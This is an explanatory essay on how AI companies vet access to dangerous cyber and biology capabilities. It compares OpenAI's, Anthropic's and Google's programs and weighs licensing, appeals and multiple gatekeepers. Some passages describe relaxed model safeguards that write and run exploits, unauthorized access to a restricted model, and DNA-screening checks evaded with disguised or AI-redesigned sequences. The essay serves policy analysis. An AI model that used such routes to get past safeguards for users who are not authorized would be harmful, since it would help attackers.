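# Should Private AI Companies Decide Who Gets Access to Dangerous Capabilities?

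## What does it mean for an AI company to license dangerous capabilities?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now restrict certain abilities of their models to people and organizations they have checked. An AI model is the trained program behind a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, and its developer is the company that trains it and controls access to it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both restrict access in this way.

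The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text-writing model, in stages and shared it with selected partners, citing the risk of disinformation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI, treats the restrictions of 2026 more as a consolidation of that approach than a break with it. But the process has become more elaborate since 2019, and now includes application forms, identity checks, contracts and several tiers of access.

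### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could help a user cause severe harm. Vetted access means releasing such a capability only to applicants a gatekeeper has checked and approved. A gatekeeper is any party that can prevent harm by refusing to provide a good or service a wrongdoer needs. AI developers are gatekeepers for their models' capabilities, as pharmacists are for controlled drugs.

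In the best-known example, from computer security, Anthropic gave only about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's introduction to the scheme, attributes this skill to the model's general strength in programming, because a model that can understand and change complex software can also find its weak points. By June these organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Engineers have to repair each flaw, and until the repair reaches users, an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it to break in.

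In biology, too, designing a vaccine and making a virus more harmful require some of the same knowledge, such as how the virus enters cells and escapes the immune system. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application page for vetted organizations, lists vaccine development, diagnostics and public-health work among the approved uses and acknowledges that people could misuse the same abilities. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved institutions receive more detailed answers on dual-use topics (those with both helpful and harmful applications), but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons.

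A model's answer helps an attacker more in cybersecurity than in biology. Working attack code is already most of the weapon, while a biological attacker still has to do the laboratory work. For that reason, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to real-world biological risk. It also warns that broadly suppressing these capabilities could impede medicine and defensive research.

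In both fields, the early steps of legitimate and harmful work look alike, so a developer can seldom tell from a request alone who is asking and why. Refusing everyone would hurt defenders most, since they are the ones who ask openly. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on using access to AI to favor cyber defenders, therefore proposes judging dual-use security requests by who makes them. Automated filters would refuse these requests from most users. Researchers who had proved their identity could still make them, and the developer would monitor what they did with the answers.

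### The parts of a licensing system

That move makes vetted access resemble licensing. A license is permission to do or obtain something otherwise off limits. An authority grants it on conditions and can withdraw it. (This differs from a software license, the ordinary contract under which a customer runs a program.) A full licensing system has eight parts, which the table sets out for driving and for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as the company described it in late 2026. The program relaxes some of Claude's restrictions for security professionals.

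| Part | Driving license | Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The law forbids everyone to drive without a license | Anthropic blocks some security requests on its own models |
| Criteria | Public rules on age, eyesight and skill | Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants; supplying it does not guarantee approval |
| Application | Form, proof of identity, test | Online form, identity or business check, account of the work |
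| Decision | An examiner applies the public rules | Anthropic decides, and reviews the highest tier with the US government |
| Conditions | Glasses, class of vehicle | Security measures; no work for clients without separate approval |
| Monitoring | Police and cameras | Anthropic retains users' data to look for misuse, with some exemptions |
| Withdrawal | A court or agency acts on grounds set in law | Anthropic acts at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies |
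| Appeal | A court or tribunal | Anthropic describes none; a refused applicant may reapply after seven days |

Anthropic has built a working equivalent of every part of a licensing system between the ban and the appeal. Some parts are stricter than the government versions, since no licensing office asks drivers to record every journey. The criteria are looser than those for a government license. OpenAI lists the factors it weighs for its cyber program, Daybreak, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It does not say how much each factor counts, so applicants cannot work out the result in advance.

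The missing ban matters for safety because a developer's refusal covers only its own models, whereas a driving ban applies on every road. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If they did, an attacker would have no reason to apply to Anthropic. A careful developer would still turn away doubtful applicants, some of them legitimate, but its refusals would provide less protection.

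The lack of an appeal matters for fairness. In an appeal, someone who did not make the decision reviews whether it was right, but when an applicant reapplies, the same company assesses whether the new evidence is better. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or reveal which checks led to it. In a thread on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, OpenAI's support told a security researcher that the process allowed neither retries nor appeals. According to OpenAI's later help pages, applicants can try again in some cases. The pages also describe a fault in OpenAI's verification process, after which the company removed access from the affected accounts, apologized, and invited the account holders to reapply, without promising to restore access.

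### Three decisions

Arguments about vetted access often run three decisions together:

- which capabilities to restrict;
- who qualifies for them, which covers both the criteria and their application to each case;
- who reviews the other two decisions and can reverse them.

RUSI similarly asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse is available to people who are denied access.

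A single company can make all three, but it doesn't have to. In June 2026, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI had built the model and would run it, but officials had the final say on who qualified. The company accepted this for a short test period but objected to it as a long-term default.

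Separating these decisions also makes it clear which of them a proposal would affect. In October 2026 Anthropic told the governor of California that officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. This would let courts check a developer's decision about what to restrict, but only when the developer had restricted too little. It would not help a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses) whose application Anthropic had refused.

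OpenAI has claimed to avoid most or all of the decision about who qualifies. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria and automated checks, which may well make the treatment of applicants more even. But OpenAI still chooses the criteria, so it decides who qualifies by setting the rules instead of judging each case.

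### Lawful, wise and legitimate

A decision about who gets access to a dangerous capability is lawful if it breaks no law, wise if it is likely to turn out well, and legitimate if whoever made it had the right to make it binding on others. Political philosophers dispute what gives someone that right, but most would agree that good judgment alone does not.

Suppose the railing on an apartment building's shared roof terrace has come loose. One resident, a builder, notices it, padlocks the terrace door, and gives keys to the neighbors she trusts to stay away from the edge. If neither the law nor the lease forbids this, her decision is lawful, and it is wise because the railing is dangerous. Her neighbors can still ask who put her in charge, since the terrace belongs to all of them and the building has a residents' association for such matters. Now suppose the association votes to remove the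 padlock in time for a summer party. It had the right to decide, but it decided badly. If the fire code required the door to stay unlocked, a vote to keep the padlock would have come from the proper body and for a sensible reason, but it would have been unlawful.

*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an April 2026 article in the American law and policy journal Just Security, in effect compares Anthropic to the builder. It calls the company's choices over Mythos reasonable, but points out that no regulator could have demanded them and no government could have stopped Anthropic from choosing otherwise. The next company might choose worse. The article concludes that democracies should not depend on the restraint of corporate leaders when power grids and hospitals are at stake. Defenders of private control can point to a weakness in the comparison, which is that the terrace is common property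 while Mythos belongs to Anthropic.

The claim that no government could have stopped Anthropic soon needed qualification. On June 12 the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. The Commerce Department later lifted the order. The government did have a way to intervene, though it came from export law and was designed for another purpose.

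An order from a public official does not settle whether access is legitimate either. RUSI contrasts two ways governments claim access to models. In the European Union, the AI Act gives a public office published powers to request information from developers and evaluate their models, so people subject to those powers can read the rules. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary government preview of models above a classified threshold, so nobody outside can check whether officials apply it evenly.

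### Five arrangements

There are at least five ways to assign the power to decide who gets access. They differ in how much of that power the developer keeps and in who can correct a mistake.

1. **The company acting alone.** The developer chooses what to restrict, picks the users and hears any complaint. Anthropic's first release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits this description.

2. **The company under informal pressure.** The developer still announces the decision, but officials have pressed for it without a law or order that requires it, a practice known as jawboning. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol followed a government request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* *Model Licensing System*, describes an administration framework, still unpublished in mid-October, as licensing in all but name. Cato Institute's *We're Setting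 Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian think tank, objects that no statute limits such demands and that no one has said which agency judges compliance. It also reports an official's warning that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A request backed by that kind of warning is hard to refuse.

3. **The company under legal duty.** A statute tells the developer to check its customers and punishes it if it fails, which makes it a deputized gatekeeper. Banks already work this way. They must carry out know-your-customer checks, which verify who a client is and what the client intends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the same duty for cloud companies that rent out the computing power needed to train large models, with penalties that rise from fines to criminal prosecution. For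 access to the models themselves, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds no binding verification regime and no standard threshold for what counts as dangerous.

4. **A supervised self-regulatory organization.** Developers would belong to an industry body that wrote and enforced common rules on access. A public agency would have to approve the rules and could review the body's decisions. American stockbrokers work under a system of this type. A refused applicant would have somewhere to go other than the company that refused her.

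5. **A public licensing body.** An agency created by statute would decide who qualifies, under published criteria and with an appeal to the courts. Most current proposals for public control stop short of this, because they would license or block models and leave the vetting of users to the developer. Just Security wants governments to license the largest training runs and to have the power to pause a release. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators discussed a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, with a right for companies to challenge the decision in federal court. As of late October, CNA reported, Congress had not moved forward on it.

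## How do AI companies decide who gets access?

No law settles who gets access, so the companies decide. OpenAI opened an application process in February 2026 and has since added stricter levels. Anthropic started in April with organizations it had chosen, and later let others apply.

### OpenAI's application process

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The company had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and had added classifiers, automated filters that look for suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that these safeguards could also hinder honest work. Under the program, users who verified their identity would face fewer refusals, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

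OpenAI asked individuals for a photo of a government-issued ID, which the verification company Persona processed. Businesses applied through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

An ID shows who an applicant is, but reveals little about what she plans to do. Checking it is still useful, because someone who has misused a model under her own name will find it harder to come back under another. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its current application form for organizations, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that it relies on them in combination with other safeguards.

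On April 14, 2026, OpenAI added access levels for users willing to provide further proof that they worked in cyber defense. The highest level unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less often and to help with reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named the first organizations to join, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and Cloudflare. It also gave the model to the American and British government institutes that test AI systems so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

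OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allowed. OpenAI first asked for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a publicly known weakness. The ordinary GPT-5.5 blocked the request or offered harmless substitutes, such as a tool for checking which systems needed an update. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a test program to run it on. OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a smaller group could use, wrote the exploit and tried it on a test service.

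OpenAI can't tell from that last request who owns the live system, so it has to rely on its vetting, the user's promise to test only systems she has permission to test, and its monitoring. It prohibits even approved users from some activities, including stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks, such as penetration tests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for users without approval and 2.0% for users with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself and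 filled it with the kind of work Red is for, so the test doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive tasks. But it suggests that people authorized to attack systems gain little from Blue.

GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. OpenAI rated its hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework, and first released it to selected Red customers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The company added monitoring for cyber tasks and checks on whether the model's behavior matches what the user is authorized to do.

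By late November 2026 OpenAI offered four levels of access:

| Level | Evidence OpenAI asks for | What it unlocks | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None beyond an ordinary account | General security work, such as reviewing and repairing code | Standard safeguards on every request |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals: proof of identity and age, a paid plan, a physical security key. Organizations: an intake form and a business check | Fewer refusals on some general models, for tasks such as malware analysis and incident response | Monitoring, usage policies and most existing safeguards |
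| Daybreak Red | Organizations only: separate approval, stronger verification, a company-wide login system | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on more of the general models, for penetration testing and exploit development | Monitoring, and a ban on testing systems without permission |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red approval, separate approval for the model, a verified security setup | The most capable of OpenAI's cyber models | Cyber-specific monitoring; by default, requests must come from approved networks |

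Monitoring depends on OpenAI being able to see what users do. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not store their requests or the model's answers. Approval for Daybreak does not include this arrangement. In April, OpenAI warned that it might restrict its more permissive models for customers with zero data retention and for those who reached the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about who is using them and why.

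For an organization, the process starts with an intake form. Persona then runs a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of a know-your-customer check. After that, OpenAI runs what its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide calls "internal eligibility and suitability checks" and tells the organization which tier it may use. An organization that passes still has to turn on access for particular employees or projects. OpenAI also says that a contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

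Public agencies responsible for defending networks also need a private company's approval to use its cyber models. OpenAI has given its models to NATO's communications agency, to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. ENISA used them to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and the software's developers have published fixes for all four.

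### One researcher's application

A hypothetical security researcher looks for flaws in open-source software and reports them to its maintainers. She has no employer, so she applies to OpenAI as an individual. The steps below follow the company's help pages as of late November 2026. Each ends with a note on whether OpenAI publishes the criteria.

1. She finds out whether she can apply. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region. Its troubleshooting guide does not list the regions it excludes. *Criteria partly published.*

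2. She secures her account. She needs a paid plan and a setting called Advanced Account Security, which turns off passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. She also needs at least one physical security key, a small device that proves she is the person signing in. OpenAI describes the requirement in detail and names two models of key it does not accept. *Criteria published.*

3. She verifies her identity. If the check fails, the website may offer another attempt. If it doesn't, the result stands, and support staff won't explain it. *Criteria unpublished.*

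4. OpenAI reviews the application. Completing every earlier step does not guarantee approval. The company considers, among other factors, whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and it may ask about her organization and its capabilities. A bank can answer that easily. The researcher has only her record of reported flaws, and the help pages do not explain how much such a record counts. *Factors published, weights unpublished.*

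5. She starts work with Daybreak Blue. She may examine only systems that she owns or has explicit permission to test. GPT-6 Sol now refuses fewer of her requests, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. OpenAI may still block a request that looks high-risk or too ambiguous, and she can't tell in advance exactly where that line falls. *Criteria partly published.*

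6. She needs more than Blue allows. To show that a flaw is serious, she may have to build an advanced exploit, which is work for Red. In August OpenAI described Red as available to approved individuals. By late November it no longer accepted individual applications, although it acknowledged that some individuals might have access "as an exception". *Criteria for exceptions unpublished.*

7. She loses her access. If she turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key registered, OpenAI can withdraw its approval. The notice tells her which requirement she failed, and she can correct it and go through verification again, with no guarantee that OpenAI will readmit her. The company may also withdraw access over some other "eligibility or policy decision". In that case, the guide simply refers her to the notice. *Criteria published for account security, unpublished for other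 decisions.*

Some users have described losing access much as in the last step. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported receiving a welcome email, using Daybreak Blue for a day, and then finding the account marked as unverified, with no explanation. A user in another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), reported a similar loss on August 19. The screen read, "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time". A user can't tell from that message whether to try again, which could help if a document didn't scan properly but not if OpenAI considers the user ineligible.

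These are users' reports, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the details. But they are consistent with the company's later admission that a fault in its verification process led it to remove some accounts' access.

In the researcher's case, OpenAI discloses the most about how she must protect her account and the least about how it judges her. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an impostor who knew exactly how the company checks documents could prepare for it. But that risk does not justify withholding its grounds for making exceptions for Red.

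Some security researchers complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The size of the disadvantage depends on how closely the open-weight models match OpenAI's.

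### Anthropic's chosen partners

Anthropic took a narrower approach when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave selected organizations access for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing, and did not release the model to the public.

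According to *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026), the launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Google and Nvidia also took part. Around 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

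The choice of partners makes sense because a flaw in an operating system or a widely used open-source program affects everyone who runs it, so one repair can protect millions of people. Giving the model first to those who can make such repairs probably does more good per user than any other way of allocating it. This approach works less well for organizations that mainly run other people's software, such as hospitals and water companies. They benefit when a supplier repairs its product, but they also have systems of their own that no supplier will check.

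In June, Anthropic added about 150 more of these organizations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported. NATO and ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report that SiliconANGLE cites. Anthropic required new participants to meet its security criteria, Tolomia (2026) noted in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*.

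The general public still could not use the model. CyberScoop reported in June that Anthropic said it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Meanwhile, the company offered Claude Security, which was built on a less capable public model and had helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Organizations outside Glasswing could therefore get some AI help finding and repairing flaws, but not from Anthropic's best model for the job.

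In an opinion article for the think tank CEPA, Elly Rostoum wrote that Anthropic was in practice "behaving like a regulator" because it set the terms on which others could use the model and learn about the flaws it found. The White House had limited the company's control by opposing its plans to widen access, but Anthropic had drawn up the original access list.

Comcast, an American cable and broadband provider that used Mythos, also wants clearer rules. It ran the model on 258 of its most important systems and caught a critical flaw in how a public-facing platform checked users' identity, according to an Anthropic case study cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Comcast's Elizabeth Chernow Presses for Published Rules on Who Gets Early Access* (2026). Chernow, a policy executive at Comcast, and her colleagues warned in May that if developers hand out access case by case, "entire segments of critical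 infrastructure may be left vulnerable". In September she called for published rules on which defenders get early access. She also proposed that NIST, the US standards agency, draft criteria for judging how well a model can hack.

Comcast would probably benefit from rules that favored operators of critical infrastructure, so its proposal is partly self-interested. But the complaint is still hard to dismiss, because a small telephone company that Anthropic left out in April had no published standard it could use to check whether Anthropic had overlooked it or considered and rejected it.

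Anthropic has since moved closer to an application system. Its Cyber Verification Program at first covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic announced that it was expanding the program and creating a $35 million fund of credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. The fund began with a small number of large grants, so here too Anthropic chose whose work to support.

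On October 6 Anthropic relaunched the program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, the newer Opus and Sonnet models, and future models. Security teams now apply for the tier that suits their work. Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier, so Anthropic's spring selection carried over for them.

### Other companies and biology

Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on September 30, 2026, with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

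Reflection AI, a smaller developer, put a hacking agent called Laser behind a vetted-access program on November 17. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Laser conducts penetration tests, and its users must be verified organizations that use it for defense, according to Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool*. The company can decide who uses Laser, but its main model, Beam, is open-weight, so it can't take back copies that people have downloaded. It's unclear how much of Laser's work a skilled user could do with Beam alone.

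OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program works through institutions. A university or company can confirm that a scientist works there and take some responsibility for what she does with the answers. As with Daybreak Red, the drawback is that a qualified person without an institution has no obvious way to get access.

### Choosing users and controlling access

A developer that chooses its users carefully can still lose control over who uses its model if security fails. In spring 2026, people without Anthropic's authorization gained access to Mythos, which the company had described as too dangerous to release widely. The incident does not by itself show that Anthropic chose the wrong partners.

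The developer only partly controls that security. An approved organization has employees, contractors and suppliers, and an outsider might take over any account that can reach the model. When Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organizations to about 200, it gave more defenders a chance to repair their systems, but it also created more places where access could leak. Its security criteria for new participants therefore matter regardless of the participants' intentions.

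Several of OpenAI's requirements are meant to keep unapproved people from using an approved customer's access. A physical security key makes it much harder for a thief to use a stolen password. Red customers must use single sign-on, a central login through which an employer can remove a departing employee's access. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests sent directly from a customer's software must by default come from network addresses that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen credential should be of little use elsewhere. None of these measures would stop an approved employee from misusing the model, so the monitoring continues after approval.

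Such controls also affect who can qualify. A large bank will usually have a central login system and staff to run it, while a small water company may not. International Business Times reported that OpenAI is supporting a $1 billion program that helps public agencies and providers of essential services with small budgets pay for access. Even with a subsidy, a utility with no security staff would need someone to set up the controls and repair the flaws the model finds.

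## Do competing developers apply the same standards?

The same applicant can qualify for one developer's program and not another's, because each company sets its own rules. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen chosen organizations, while OpenAI announced that it was opening its program to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) pointed out that the two companies were responding to similar risks. The models may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for wide release.

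The programs have since multiplied and grown more alike. Google opened its own in September, with more than 650 participating partners at launch (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). These partners get a version of Gemini with looser safeguards on security work, which Google offers only to "trusted defenders" (Google, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the terms. The table compares the three largest programs as of late 2026.

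| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Google DeepMind: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities restricted | Malware analysis, penetration testing, exploit development; specialized cyber models | Malware analysis, exploit validation, penetration testing | A specialized model for finding and repairing flaws |
| Who may apply | Individuals for Blue; organizations for Blue and Red | Individuals for the lowest tier; organizations for all three | Organizations, through a Google Cloud account team |
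| Identity evidence | Individuals: government ID. Organizations: business check | Individuals: government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie. Organizations: also legal name, address, registration number | Background check on security history and ethical record |
| Published criteria | Factors published; weights not published | Evidence listed for each tier; no guarantee of approval | Priority groups named; the page mentions "our criteria" without listing them |
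| Continuing monitoring | Yes, with more for GPT-6 Cyber | Yes; users must accept data retention unless exempt | Organizations must track employees' access and use |
| Stated appeal | Not published; some applicants may retry | Not published; applicants may reapply after seven days | None mentioned in Google's launch post |

Among smaller developers, Reflection AI vets the users of its hacking agent, and Cogent Security restricts its VR-1 model to vetted organizations, according to the company's *Cogent Unveils VR-1, the First Mythos-Class Frontier AI Model*. With these two, at least five companies check applicants for access to similar abilities.

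### Where the rules diverge

The three large programs all evaluate applicants on who they are, whether their work is defensive and how well they protect their accounts. The programs differ more in what they accept as proof and in their rules about whom applicants work for.

A penetration-testing firm with six employees would face different rules at each developer. Anthropic publishes requirements for small firms without an industry accreditation: a business registration at least a year old, public information about the firm's services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The firm then needs separate approval to work for clients. OpenAI doesn't publish an equivalent list, and it refers companies that want to serve outside customers to a partner program. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get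 the findings* (2026) reported that the sixteen partners OpenAI named in August were mostly large companies such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco. Google limits access to an organization's internal security teams, so the firm's clients would have a better chance of getting access than the firm itself.

A contractor that works mainly for the police or the military would have a better chance of getting access from some companies than from others. In October, Anthropic wrote that it took "a more cautious approach" to organizations with such customers, because they were more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. OpenAI has a separate government track that contractors can use, though only for approved defensive work. Google puts governments among its first priorities. Each policy is defensible, since government agencies both defend public networks and break into other people's.

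Standards can also vary within one program. Safeguards for OpenAI's partners may include identity checks, logging and human oversight, but Help Net Security found that no fixed set applied to every job.

The programs are most alike in the recourse they offer. Anthropic gave one approved customer a form for reporting requests that its filters had wrongly blocked, and OpenAI's approved customers can take such complaints to its support staff. An applicant refused access altogether can usually only apply again.

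The developers' safety frameworks don't determine who qualifies for access. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, governs how capable a model is, not who may use it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* noted.

### Five gates or one

A hypothetical example can illustrate the effect of having several gatekeepers. Suppose five developers offer similar capabilities, and each wrongly approves 5% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 20% of legitimate ones. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or lower. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so one developer's mistake about an applicant doesn't make another developer more likely to make the same mistake.

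A malicious applicant who tries all five developers has a 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, chance of being refused by every one, and so a 22.6% chance of at least one approval. All five refuse a legitimate applicant with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A single licensor would approve a malicious applicant 5% of the time and refuse a legitimate one 20% of the time.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are malicious. A single licensor would approve one malicious applicant about half the time and turn away roughly 2,000 legitimate ones. The five developers together would let in two malicious applicants, on average, and leave only about three legitimate ones without access. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm one more attacker could do and how much protection the 2,000 rejected legitimate applicants would have provided.

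In practice, developers' errors won't be independent. A researcher without an employer lacks the same documents wherever she applies, and a convincing fake company may fool every developer that checks the same business registry. Outside pressures can also lead developers to make similar decisions. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that security worries, scarce computing power and US government involvement will all narrow access to the best models, especially for users outside the United States. A foreign hospital that applies to five developers might therefore have little more chance of getting access than if it had applied to one.

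Shared criteria would strengthen this effect. If all five developers applied the same rules to the same evidence, they would make the same mistakes, and the results would match those of a single licensor. If they reached the same decision on half of all applicants and judged the rest independently, the results would fall between those of a single licensor and those of five fully independent developers.

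If developers shared a blocklist of everyone they refused, and all honored it, an applicant's first refusal would end their chances everywhere. A narrower list could include only applicants whom a developer had evidence against. The results below assume that applicants try one developer at a time, and that developers find such evidence for half of the malicious applicants they refuse and mistakenly list one in twenty of the legitimate applicants they refuse.

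| Arrangement | Malicious applicant gets at least one approval | Legitimate applicant gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Single licensor | 5% | 20% |
| Five developers, independent errors | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| Five developers, same decision for half of applicants | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| Five developers, shared list of every refusal | 5% | 20% |
| Five developers, shared list based on evidence | 9.3% | 1.3% |

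The evidence-based list works better than partly shared criteria, both at stopping attackers and at giving legitimate applicants access. Sharing evidence about particular people stops some attackers from trying another developer, while legitimate applicants whom one developer misjudged can usually still apply to another. This advantage depends on keeping the list accurate, because a person listed by mistake loses the chance of access from all five developers.

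### The case for and against variety

Some users who have trouble with one company's verification already turn to a competitor. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user rejected by OpenAI's program reported that Anthropic had verified him "instantly". In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reported working with Claude through Anthropic's program while waiting for OpenAI to fix a fault. Nobody has confirmed these accounts, but they show how a rival's program can limit the damage from one company's mistake.

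But an attacker looking for a weak check would behave the same way. When OpenAI refuses an applicant and Anthropic approves her, an outsider can't tell which company was right.

An attacker could also apply to every developer or seek out the most lenient one. Suppose four of the five never approved a malicious applicant and the fifth approved one in five. An attacker who applied to all five would have a 20% chance of success, and one who knew which developer was lax would have the same chance with a single application. The strict developers would lose revenue by refusing customers without much reducing the danger.

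Variety also lets developers try out rules and copy the ones that work. Anthropic's route for small testing firms is an obvious candidate for copying, because a firm can supply certificates and past reports without being large or famous. But rivals can tell whether it works only if Anthropic publishes how many firms it admitted that way and how many of them misused the model.

Differing standards are harder to reconcile with fairness. If two equally qualified researchers apply to different companies and only one is given access, the other was refused because of the company she chose, not because of her work. This matters less if she can easily switch, and more if one developer's model is far better than the rest or her employer has already built its systems around the company that refused her.

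### Screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have vetted customers for more than fifteen years without a common legal requirement to do so. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, compare orders with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. When an order matches, staff look into whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Companies outside the group can do less screening.

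Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested these checks with the FBI's approval. They ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers and reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped them. The test covered one set of disguises, so it doesn't establish how often a real attacker would succeed. But it does show that separate companies can make the same mistakes. Nearly all of these providers did, so having 38 sets of checks made the system hardly any safer than having one.

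A weakness that companies share can also be easier to repair. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, without physically making any, and ran more than 70,000 of the resulting variants through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many variants. The makers then updated their software, and the team reported in *Science* in October 2025 that the new versions caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. One group's discovery thus improved screening at every company that used the updated software.

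The US has left much of this to the providers. The federal government has asked them in guidance since 2010 to screen orders, but has not required it. Under a 2024 White House framework, recipients of federal research money were to buy only from providers that screened, but this did not apply to purchases made with private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed the deadline, and at the start of 2026 no federal law required every provider to screen.

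A DNA order shows what the customer wants to make, but a security request to an AI model seldom reveals its purpose. AI developers therefore depend more than DNA suppliers on knowing the customer, and their programs differ most in how they do this.

### Attempts at common criteria

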